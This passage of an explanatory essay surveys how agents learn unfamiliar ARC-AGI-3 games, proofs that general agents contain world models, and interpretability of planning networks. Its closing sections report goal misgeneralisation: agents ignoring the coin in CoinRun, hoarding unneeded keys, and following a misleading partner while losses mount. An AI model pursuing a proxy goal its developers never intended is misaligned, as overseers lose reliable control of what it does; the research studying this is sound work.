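A more recent system, WARC, keeps changing its weights while it plays. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built WARC for ARC-AGI-3. It is a fairly small network that predicts the next screen from the last three screens and actions. They first trained it on recordings of people playing other games. In a new game, it makes a prediction, receives the actual result, and then takes 20 small training steps on a mixture of recent and older moves before predicting again.

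To measure how fast WARC learns, the researchers logged 69 recurring rules in the programs of 20 public games, such as a tile that rotates the key whenever the player steps on it. WARC then followed recordings of human play, and the researchers counted how often each rule had operated before WARC could predict its effects. They scored only the cells that the rule changed, because copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of all cells right. A rule counted as learned once WARC's accuracy reached 80% and stayed there to the end of the recordings.

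| System | Accuracy on changed cells | Share of rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| WARC, trained on other games and updating during play | 69.1% | 81% |
| The same network, updating during play but with no earlier training | 35.0% | 49% |
| Lookup of what followed similar patches of screen before | 32.9% | 23% |
| WARC, trained on other games but not updating | 18.4% | 14% |

Earlier training contributes little by itself, but it makes learning during play far more effective. This fits the human experiments by Dubey and colleagues, in which prior knowledge sped up learning without replacing it. WARC still learns much more slowly than a person. It had learned half of the rules after about 80 occurrences, whereas a person probably understands what the plus sign in ls20 does after seeing it turn the blue shape two or three times.

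Better predictions also did little to improve play. Onoda and colleagues put WARC inside a graph explorer, where it ranked actions by how novel their predicted results were. This raised the explorer's efficiency score only from 0.15 to 0.46, presumably out of 100. An agent that can predict the results of its moves still has to work out which results are worth pursuing, and WARC has no method for doing that.

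### Treating the rules as a theory

The third method treats learning a game as something like science. The agent considers many possible sets of rules, each written as a short program, and adjusts its confidence in each as evidence comes in. The best-known example is EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), which Pedro Tsividis and colleagues introduced in 2021. It came close to human learning speed on 90 games in the style of early arcade titles, needing only minutes of play.

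Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, extend this approach to an agent that can also take advice. Their games are written in the Video Game Description Language, in which a game consists of types of object, the effects of collisions, rewards, and conditions for winning and losing. A candidate theory T is a complete game in that language. After experience E and a piece of advice L, the agent's confidence in the theory follows Bayes' rule:

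P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

P(T) is the agent's confidence in a theory before seeing any evidence, and it favours theories with few rules. For instance, it assumes that any two kinds of object have a one in four chance of interacting, and that the destruction of any given kind has a one in ten chance of counting towards winning or losing. P(E | T) is how well the theory predicts what happened. The agent works this out by replaying its own actions inside the theory, 20 times for each event, since some games involve chance.

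Suppose the player touches a yellow block and dies. The player dies in all 20 replays under the theory that yellow blocks are deadly, but in only two under the theory that a randomly moving red object was the cause. This one death therefore makes the first theory ten times more credible relative to the second.

A game with five objects has more than 10^20 possible theories, so the agent can't examine them all. It keeps 20 at a time. Periodically, it drops the less credible ones, copies the better ones, and tries changing a single rule in each. It always accepts a change that makes a theory more probable. It has a 50% chance of accepting one that halves the theory's probability, which stops it from settling too early on a theory that is only slightly wrong.

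The agent uses the same 20 theories to choose what to do next. Its possible targets are collisions it can cause, and it gives each one two values. The first is how much the collision should help it win, according to the best current theory. The second is how much the theories disagree about what would happen. If the player has lives to spare, a block that is deadly under half of the theories and treasure under the other half is worth touching for the information alone.

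To estimate P(L | T), the agent uses a language model to judge how likely a person who believed theory T would be to write this advice. For example, a person is more likely to write "Avoid yellow" if they believe yellow kills. The agent can also run this process in reverse, turning its best theory into advice for the next player. In experiments with 120 people and ten games, Colas and colleagues found that such advice helped both people and models avoid risky collisions and make key discoveries sooner. StochasticGoose could not have given such advice, because its knowledge of what was clickable existed only as network weights.

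The method's weakness is the language its theories are written in. The language gives the agent objects, collisions and the idea that a game might end when all the objects of some kind are gone. The agent can't learn a rule that the language can't express, however long it plays. It also receives the game as a set of objects, so it doesn't have to find them in a grid of coloured cells. In Chollet's accounting, all of this amounts to a lot of prior knowledge.

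### Writing the game as code

A language model that can program isn't limited to a fixed rule language, because it can write any rule that ordinary code can express. In *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a Python copy of the game while playing it. One part of the copy takes a screen and an action and returns the next screen, and the other takes a screen and returns whether the level is won. At the start of a game, the first part always returns the screen unchanged, and the second always returns that the level is not won.

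Play then runs in a loop:

1. *Check.* The harness replays every move made so far through the copy. If a predicted screen differs from the real one in even a single cell, the agent has to revise the code, and the harness blocks further moves until the whole history matches.
2. *Plan.* The harness searches inside the copy for the shortest route to a winning screen. This costs no moves in the real game.
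3. *Guess the aim.* If the search finds no route, the harness looks for reachable screens that resemble progress. It favours screens where a colour has vanished, then those where a new colour has appeared, then a burst of change in one small area or a change to much of the screen. The agent turns the best candidate into a test for winning. The test must come out false for every screen seen so far, since none of those ended the level.
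4. *Predict and act.* The agent commits to a prediction before each real move and stops at the first one that fails.

If there is no promising candidate either, the agent makes one exploratory move, such as pressing a button it hasn't tried.

The loop separates mistakes about the rules from mistakes about how to win. If the agent reaches exactly the screen it was aiming for and the level doesn't end, its guess about how to win was wrong, and it never tries that guess again. If a prediction fails before the agent gets there, its understanding of the rules needs correcting, and its guess about how to win may still be right.

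In the game with five tiles, an agent of this kind might start by pressing the right button. The square moves, contradicting the agent's prediction that nothing would change, so the agent writes a rule for that button. It guesses that reaching the grey tile wins, tries it on move 2, and rules it out. On move 3, it learns what the left button does. It tries the white tile next and reaches it on move 6, when the grey tile unexpectedly turns green. The agent adds a rule for that change and rules out the white tile, because the square is on it and the level hasn't ended. It reaches the green tile four moves later.

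That makes 10 moves instead of 13, a small improvement. But on the second level, the agent already knows all the rules and can plan the optimal route of 12 moves, while the search program needs 27. The code also predicts what button presses will do when the agent has never made them, in places it has never been. The agent would use a few presses on the lamps and could then ignore them.

But the agent can't tell from the first level exactly how to win. "Reach the green tile" and "reach the right-hand end once the white tile has been used" both fit everything that happened there. On the second level, the white tile is at the right-hand end, so an agent that wrote down the second aim would expect to win as soon as it stepped on that tile. When the level carried on, the agent would have to look for another aim.

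Something very similar happened in a real game, ft09, where clicking recolours tiles. After Twin finished the first level, its test for winning was also true of the new, unsolved board. Twin had written a test that described one finished board, and had to replace it with a general condition.

### How well Twin plays

Twin scored 93.3 out of 100 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using GPT-5.6 Sol as its coding agent. The same model scored 61.1 in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding harness, and 7.8 when it played directly. Twin cleared 179 of 183 levels and beat the human baseline on 158 of them. It finished the game ls20 in 515 moves, compared with a human baseline of 776.

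The 7.8 isn't quite comparable with the other scores, because it comes from ARC Prize's private games. On the public games, OpenAI measured direct play at 13.3, and at 38.3 when the model could keep its reasoning. It is fairer to say that a coding environment and a memory raised the score from 13.3 to 61.1, and the loop added the rest. The second step is better controlled, because Skoutnev and colleagues removed only their own harness and kept the model, the connection to the game and the sandbox the same. But they removed all the harness's parts together, so the experiment can't separate the gains from checking, planning and guessing the aim.

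The researchers also argue that these games can't have been in the model's training data, which ends in February 2026, because the games came out in March. But three of the 25, ls20, ft09 and vc33, had been public in preview versions since July 2025. Three games are too few to explain the result, but one of them, ft09, is the paper's running example.

Twin's first guess about the aim was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared. The paper describes this as inferring the goal before any reward, which somewhat overstates the result. Levels of one game usually share an aim, and Twin carries its code and notes from each level to the next, so by the second level it has normally seen a win. The figure for the 25 first levels alone would be a better test of whether Twin can infer a goal before any reward.

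Twin's code was less accurate than one would expect from its score. When Twin took an action for the first time on a given screen, it predicted the next screen perfectly 79% of the time. The researchers later tested the finished programs on actions that Twin could have taken but hadn't, and on average 70% of those predictions were perfect, ranging from 99% in the game tu93 to 10% in wa30. Twin still scored 100 on wa30, with a program that reproduced 712 of the 713 recorded moves in its history but was poor at predicting the results of new ones.

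These tests count a prediction as a failure if even one of 4,096 cells is wrong, which can make the programs look worse than they are. In the game cd82, nearly all the errors were in a progress bar along the bottom edge. Wrong predictions also do little harm to Twin, because it stops after the first failed prediction and loses only one move. In lp85, only 29% of its predictions during play were perfect, but it scored 100 there too.

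The game bp35 shows the limits of this knowledge more clearly. The screen displays about a third of the level at a time and scrolls as the player moves. Twin spent one move looking at each new place and stored what it saw. The researchers tested what its program predicted beyond the edge of the screen in places it hadn't yet visited. The program always predicted empty sky, even where the exit was. A person playing a platform game would expect more platforms.

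Twin usually guessed the aim of a game correctly, but it failed to finish two games, mainly because it had trouble finding the aim. In sp80 its predictions were 92% accurate, but it spent 928 moves on the last level without finding out how to win. In sc25 a hidden countdown made guesses about the right order of actions harder to test, and Twin used 647 moves on the fourth level. Plain Codex got further in that game by trial and error.

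This planning takes a lot of computation, which the benchmark doesn't count. Twin processed about 224,000 tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes) per move, nearly five times as many as plain Codex.

Several other systems use almost the same loop. Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, gives the model replay checks and search as optional tools, whereas Twin's harness requires the checks. Schema's developers report a score of 98.98 on the public games, but they ran a second model on games where the first did poorly and counted the better result for each game, so the score isn't comparable with Twin's. OPINE-World, which scored 78.4, uses one agent to act and another to write the code. It doesn't form a theory of the win condition until it has completed a level.

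Agents can also reach such scores without an explicit program of the game. Skoutnev and colleagues compare Twin with Prime Agent, which lets a language model rewrite its own instructions, stored skills and helper agents during play but has no dedicated model of the game. Prime Agent scored 78.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.5 with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that made up for the lack of Twin's loop.

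### Keeping the reasoning between moves

The fifth method uses the fewest components. A language model receives each screen, reasons about it privately and chooses an action, and the harness keeps that reasoning between moves. OpenAI found that in this setup GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time reasoning before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra went further, turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. A made-up example for the row of tiles might be "L/R = ±1; on W: grey→G; win = on G; plan LLRRRR", which fits everything that matters in the Python version of the game on one line.

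The harness runs Twin's code to check whether it reproduces the history. Nothing runs Astra's shorthand, so Astra has to notice for itself when its rules no longer fit what it sees. The rules it writes down also may not be what produces its next move. Changing a rule in the notes and seeing whether Astra's play changed to match would test this much better than reading the notes.

The two official harnesses provide some indirect evidence. Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its saved notes, so the notes evidently left out much of what it relied on to play efficiently. In the Standard harness, the cost of Astra's play fell from about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort to $26,000 at the maximum, because it made fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one.

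The leading entries in the 2026 competition had to use much smaller models. The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's first milestone prize, which was for the best open-source entries up to the end of June. It uses a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which plays by writing and running Python. The model can view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters or through a tool that zooms in on regions. The harness deletes the oldest messages so that the model can keep playing indefinitely. OpenAI blamed this practice for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble, but variables saved in Python can presumably outlast the deleted messages, so The Duck would lose less information. Tufa Labs won the competition in December.

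Reki, in second place, explores the game without using code. It shows pictures of recent screens to Google's Gemma model, which returns a short plan and the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, the model updates a written reflection on the game so far. Fixed rules steer exploratory clicks towards small shapes in rare colours and stop the agent from clicking on a kind of object that never responds. These hand-written rules supply roughly the knowledge that StochasticGoose had to learn. The third entry, forge, resembles Reki but can also generate several possible actions and choose between them, though this feature was turned off in its best run.

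Tufa Labs similarly found that its model played worse with tools the lab had designed by hand than when left to improvise. That seems at odds with Twin, whose elaborate harness added 32 points. The difference may be that Twin's harness gives the agent very little guidance on how to play and mostly forces it to notice when it is wrong, while a hand-built tool may commit the model to the designer's idea of what matters in a game.

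Twin's agent can't make a move until its code fits what has happened so far, so its modelling of the game is little evidence of what it would do if left alone. PRO-LONG, a system by Alexis Fox and colleagues that lets an agent search its full history with code, is more informative because it doesn't require the agent to model the game. According to Skoutnev and colleagues, PRO-LONG's agents began to build models of the game anyway, and one thought of checking its model by replaying the entire history.

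## Whether competent agents must have a model of the world

PRO-LONG's agents built models of their games without being told to, which suggests that models are useful. The first step in the argument for agency is the stronger claim that an agent can't win an unfamiliar game in few moves unless it contains information that predicts what its actions will do.

An *explicit* model is a separate component that an agent uses to plan its moves, such as Twin's Python copy of the game or MuZero's neural network trained to predict the consequences of its moves. An agent has an *implicit* model if somebody could work out how the environment behaves by studying enough of the agent's choices, or by looking closely enough inside its network, even though no separate component models the environment. Researchers call an agent *model-free* if nobody built an explicit model into it, but it may still have an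 implicit one.

The best-known case against models comes from robotics. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each had many simple parts that linked perception directly to action, and no central store of facts about the world. A well-known phrase for this idea is that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can keep looking has little need to remember or predict. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged this approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Brooks may have meant something milder than his title suggests. A historical review with the same title quotes his later remark that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all.

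A player in Brooks's spirit could win the first level of ls20 with two rules, heading for the plus sign if the two blue shapes differ and for the box if they match. The player doesn't have to predict anything, and it needs no memory because the screen always shows whether the shapes match. But somebody has to supply the rules, and they serve only one goal. They would be useless if the goal changed to finishing on the plus sign with the shapes mismatched.

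### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often credited with showing something similar about anything that controls a system. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way, which is also true of a controller that always presses the same button.

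Their own theorem treats the environment as a finite set of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P, and a complete table of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment. The theorem assumes that the table never changes, that there are at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.

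The agent receives a goal and acts on it. Goals specify what should happen now, next or eventually, and they can form sequences ("eventually reach the lever, then pull it") or alternatives joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* with failure rate δ and maximum depth n is one that satisfies

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

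for every goal of depth up to n. If the best possible player would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 has to achieve it at least 30% of the time. From the choices of any such agent, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is loosest for a transition that happens half of the time:

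| Maximum goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The last row is the most surprising, because an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate must still contain a decent estimate if it does so on very deep goals. But the estimate can still be too inaccurate to capture rare events. At depth 51, even an agent that always does as well as the best possible player can be off by 0.02 about a transition that has a probability of 0.01, so it may not know that the transition exists.

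### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to learn this from an agent without touching the lever. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can meet in one of two ways, and the agent commits to one with its first press. If it presses left, the lever must then open the door at most k times in ten pulls, and if it presses right, the lever must open the door more than k times.

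When k is 6, the "at most" half has a 35% chance of coming true and the "more than" half has a 65% chance, so an optimal agent presses right. When k is 7, the chance for "at most" rises to 62%, and the agent presses left. The researcher raises k from zero, sees the agent switch from right to left at 7, and estimates the probability as 7 out of 10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

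More pulls give a more accurate estimate, because the share of successes tends toward the true probability. Each pull adds two to the depth of the goal, one for reaching and pulling the lever and one for the result. The first press adds one more, so depth 51 means 25 pulls and depth 201 means 100. The researcher can fill in the whole table by repeating this for every combination of state, action and result.

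This does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which button is best, but not how likely it is to work. If every button has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects are, so the agent's choices give no information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that if an agent is optimal only for next-step goals, no procedure can use its choices to put any limits on a transition probability.

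An agent with one long-term aim falls somewhere in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that, for an agent starting with no knowledge of an environment with n states and m actions, learning the best policy for a single reward provides n log m bits of information about that environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, just enough to record the best action in each state. The full table for that environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. Brooks's robots had a few fixed purposes, so they could do well with knowledge on the smaller scale.

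### What the experiments recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had up to five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random moves and reconstructed the environment from the agents' choices alone. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents on the deepest goals. Most of this improvement came from experience. Deeper goals lowered the least experienced agents' error only to 0.155, because the procedure cannot recover what an agent has not learned.

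The procedure seems to have recovered nearly everything the best agents had learned. Ten thousand random moves allow about 100 tries of each action in each state, and even a direct estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure also worked even though the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because every one of them failed completely at some goals.

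However, according to an appendix, these agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model from its random moves and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model in agents designed to learn one, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

### Applying the theorem to an unfamiliar game

No agent can meet the theorem's condition in a game it hasn't explored. Two games could have the same opening screen but have their left and right buttons swapped. An agent that hasn't pressed anything can't tell which of the two it is playing. If its goal is to move one tile left on its next move, whichever button it presses will fail in one of the games. The theorem therefore describes what an agent knows once it has learned a game, whereas action efficiency counts the moves it makes while learning.

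The theorem also adds little when a game involves no chance, as seems true of ARC-AGI-3. In such a game, an agent that doesn't randomise achieves a given goal either every time or never. Any failure rate below 1 then means that it achieves every achievable goal, and it is unsurprising that such an agent knows what each action does.

Real games also break some of the other assumptions. Some games, such as bp35, hide part of the level, and many have moves that players can't undo, so not every state is reachable from every other.

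The most important gap is that the proof needs an agent that accepts whatever goal a researcher gives it, while a player of ls20 is told only to win. An agent can meet one win condition without knowing much about the rest of the game. Twin, for example, got a perfect score on wa30 with a poor program. A more relevant test would be to wait until an agent finishes a game and then give it new goals on the same board, such as reaching the box with the wrong shape. An agent that succeeded at many of these on the first attempt would come much closer to meeting the theorem's condition than one that had only won.

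### Later versions of the result

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picks a side of every bet by coin toss gets at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent with no failures at depth 51 may be off by 0.18 instead of 0.10.

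The extension to games that the agent can't fully see has odd consequences. If every state looks the same, the agent can still get its ten pulls of the lever by wandering at random, because the goals have no time limit and only the first press requires any knowledge. It may achieve the goal without knowing that it has, since the goals refer to the real states and not to what the agent sees. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result can fail if goals refer to observations instead, because when everything looks alike, an optimal agent needn't know anything about the transitions. Penalising slow play, as ARC-AGI-3 does, might also make the result fail.

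*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles partial observation more naturally, using bets about what the agent will observe after a series of actions. Its main new conclusion is that an agent must have memory to do well on these bets, even if only on average. Suppose the grey tile in the five-tile game no longer turned green after the player used the white one. A player next to the grey tile could then see the same screen in two situations, and stepping onto the tile would win in only one of them. A player whose memory didn't distinguish the two situations would have to make the same bet in both, and would lose half of the time on average.

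An agent can always bet on the likelier outcome without revealing how likely that outcome is. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by offering each bet against lotteries with different odds, which serve the same purpose as the changing value of k in the lever example. On this account, what an agent must know depends on its tasks, and it need not track differences that no task tests.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion. It proves that agents that follow instructions in language must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to what users ask for. In tabletop robotics tasks, planning with these partial models earned more reward than planning with full ones. A partial model also seems the most realistic description of what a good game player has, since the player has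 little reason to know what happens in parts of the game it never needs to visit.

### Having a model and using it

None of these results shows that an agent uses its model. An engineer could work out the best moves for every goal in the proof, print them in a table and delete the model that produced them. An agent that follows the table meets the condition, and a researcher can recover the transition probabilities from its choices, yet nothing in the agent makes a prediction. If a world model is just information sufficient to predict the effects of actions, the table counts as one. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

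Such a table need not be impossibly large, even though the number of possible goals explodes as depth increases, because the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition. Cifuentes uses simpler goals, and a table can more easily satisfy a theorem that requires less of the agent.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. The best evidence so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free network that plays the game well. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The paper tests whether the network plans, in the sense of forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their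 consequences, and letting them guide its actions.

They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict two facts about each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had evidently computed much of this information. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, giving the network extra time to compute.

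Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long route, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to start on. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long route in 98.8% of attempts, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random changes of similar strength, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples in which the network appears to drop an unworkable route and find another.

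*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network with the same design builds its routes. Certain parts of its memory, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Learned connections extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and so encode how each move changes a position. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.

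Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, after which a network trained only on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 board. They probably couldn't have known what to adjust if their account of the mechanism were badly wrong.

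So a model-free agent can have an implicit model and plan with it. The theorem also establishes little about real agents such as these, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and some pushes in Sokoban cannot be undone. These networks had only one game to learn, and Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million moves, whereas a player of ls20 has to learn new rules within a few hundred. To show that Astra uses an implicit model in the same sense, researchers would have to find its predictions about a new game inside the network, change them during play and see whether its moves changed to match.

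### Where the goals come from

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two other kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a model of the world and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their theorem derives the model from a policy and a goal. Because it takes the goals as given, it can't show that an agent has goals of its own.

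It has just as little to do with preferences. The agent with the lever picks the more likely half of the bet, and would pick the same half whether an open door was good or bad for it. The table of probabilities also doesn't need an entry for the agent, because the lever works the same way whoever pulls it.

Nayebi comes closest to showing that competence requires more than knowledge. An agent that faces several kinds of task may need a lasting internal variable that tracks which kind it is currently doing. Nayebi compares such variables to the way emotions influence attention and learning, without claiming that the agent feels anything. But keeping track of the current task is still a matter of knowing about the agent's situation. Showing that the agent prefers one task to another would require a different kind of evidence.

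## Goals that are given, inferred or carried over from training

A researcher can give an agent a specific goal, such as opening a door, but the prompt for an unfamiliar game contains only the instruction to win. "The agent's goal" may then mean any of four things. These are easiest to tell apart in the invented five-tile game, where stepping on the white tile turns the grey tile green and reaching the green tile ends the level.

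| What "the agent's goal" can mean | In the five-tile game | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The win condition | The square is on the green tile | The designer edits the game's program |
| The instruction | Win | Somebody edits the prompt |
| The agent's current hypothesis about winning | At first "reach the grey tile", later "reach the green tile" | Something unexpected happens in play |
| The disposition that training left behind | Perhaps a tendency to do what prompts ask, or to finish levels | Further training |

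Suppose the designer secretly changed the next level so that the square had to return to its starting tile. The agent would still head for the green tile, and would revise its hypothesis that reaching this tile finishes the level only when nothing happened there. Now suppose instead that the prompt asked the agent to keep the level going for as long as possible. The agent could use its original hypothesis to stay off the green tile. If it stepped onto the tile anyway, one explanation would be that the prompt had failed to override a disposition to finish levels.

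If a goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, the agent's current hypothesis about how to win fits best, because it explains individual moves. The win condition is only a fact about the game's program until the agent discovers it. The instruction explains why the agent acts on its hypothesis, and the disposition explains why it follows the instruction. An efficient player therefore does have a goal, so the second step of the argument for agency holds, but only in this thin sense of "goal".

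### Setting a goal or working one out

ARC Prize wants its games to test goal-setting, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "a cornerstone of autonomy" and traces partly to the agent's intrinsic drive. The paper's abstract and conclusion describe the same ability as inferring goals. Inferring a goal is different from setting one, but there is a reasonable case for each description.

Twin's goal is arguably inferred, because the win condition is one more hidden fact about the game. Twin corrects its test for winning just as it corrects its code for the rules. Telling Twin the win condition at the start would save it some moves, but nothing else about the agent would have to change.

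The case for saying that the agent sets its own goals is that "win" gives it very little guidance. Nothing in the five-tile game's program makes "see what the white tile does" an objective. The agent has to come up with that target, plan a route to it and drop it once it is no longer useful. People are often given equally vague aims. A new head teacher told to improve a school has to decide what to improve first, and even what would count as an improvement.

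But the head teacher's decision partly determines what counts as success, whereas the designer of ls20 determined that before anyone played. ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems to test whether agents can set intermediate goals and infer the final one. It doesn't test whether they would choose a final goal for themselves.

According to the foundation, some human testers sometimes reset a level after finding a solution so that they could finish it more efficiently, even though this usually took them longer overall and earned them nothing extra. If an AI agent did the same without being told to be efficient, that would be better evidence of an intrinsic drive than a high score is.

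### Agents that ran past the coin

Training can leave an agent with a goal that nobody gave it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't memorise them, but during training it always put the coin at the far right.

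The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training couldn't favour one goal over the other.

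*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents got the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it may have attracted them slightly.

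"Go to the right" is also only one description of what the agent learned, since it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. Two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so training may have left behind more than one disposition.

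In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display, which it already had.

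Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues tested a different solution, their company's proprietary algorithm. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and the algorithm produced two candidate goals that fitted the agent's earlier training. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. With the right goal selected and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without a person's choice.

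### Misreading the aim during play

CoinRun agents learned one fixed game and didn't have to discover a new aim each time they played. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose task was closer to ls20. It had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed from game to game and was unknown to it at the start. It gained reward for visiting the right sphere next, lost reward for visiting a wrong one, and could observe these rewards as it played.

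In training, the agent had a partner that always visited the spheres in the correct order. It learned to do the same, usually on its first try. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its losses mounted. It was disposed to follow and didn't use the evidence that following had stopped working, so its earlier success didn't show that it was using its partner to work out the aim of each new game.

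Shah and colleagues contrast this with a case where they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck. That was a failure of ability, since the agent no longer did anything well. By their definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further adjustment. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to desire it.

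The same kind of mistake can come from a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked arithmetic examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The first level of an unfamiliar game can be ambiguous in the same way, as it was for Twin in ft09. But unlike the agent with the misleading partner, Twin abandons a guess about winning when the game contradicts it.

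### How training selects between goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rarely the right and wrong goals can call for different behaviour before training fails to teach the right one. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, the agent may still have the wrong goal.

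The experiments used small mazes in which a mouse had to find cheese. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training reliably taught the mouse to look for cheese only if about 10% of levels had the cheese somewhere else. When the cheese was usually on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough.

The proposed remedy is to train more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more and more levels that expose the mistake. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1% of levels exposed the mistake to begin with, and some versions worked with fewer. However, the method needs a good estimate of the best possible result. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare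 levels, which designers may have thought about least.

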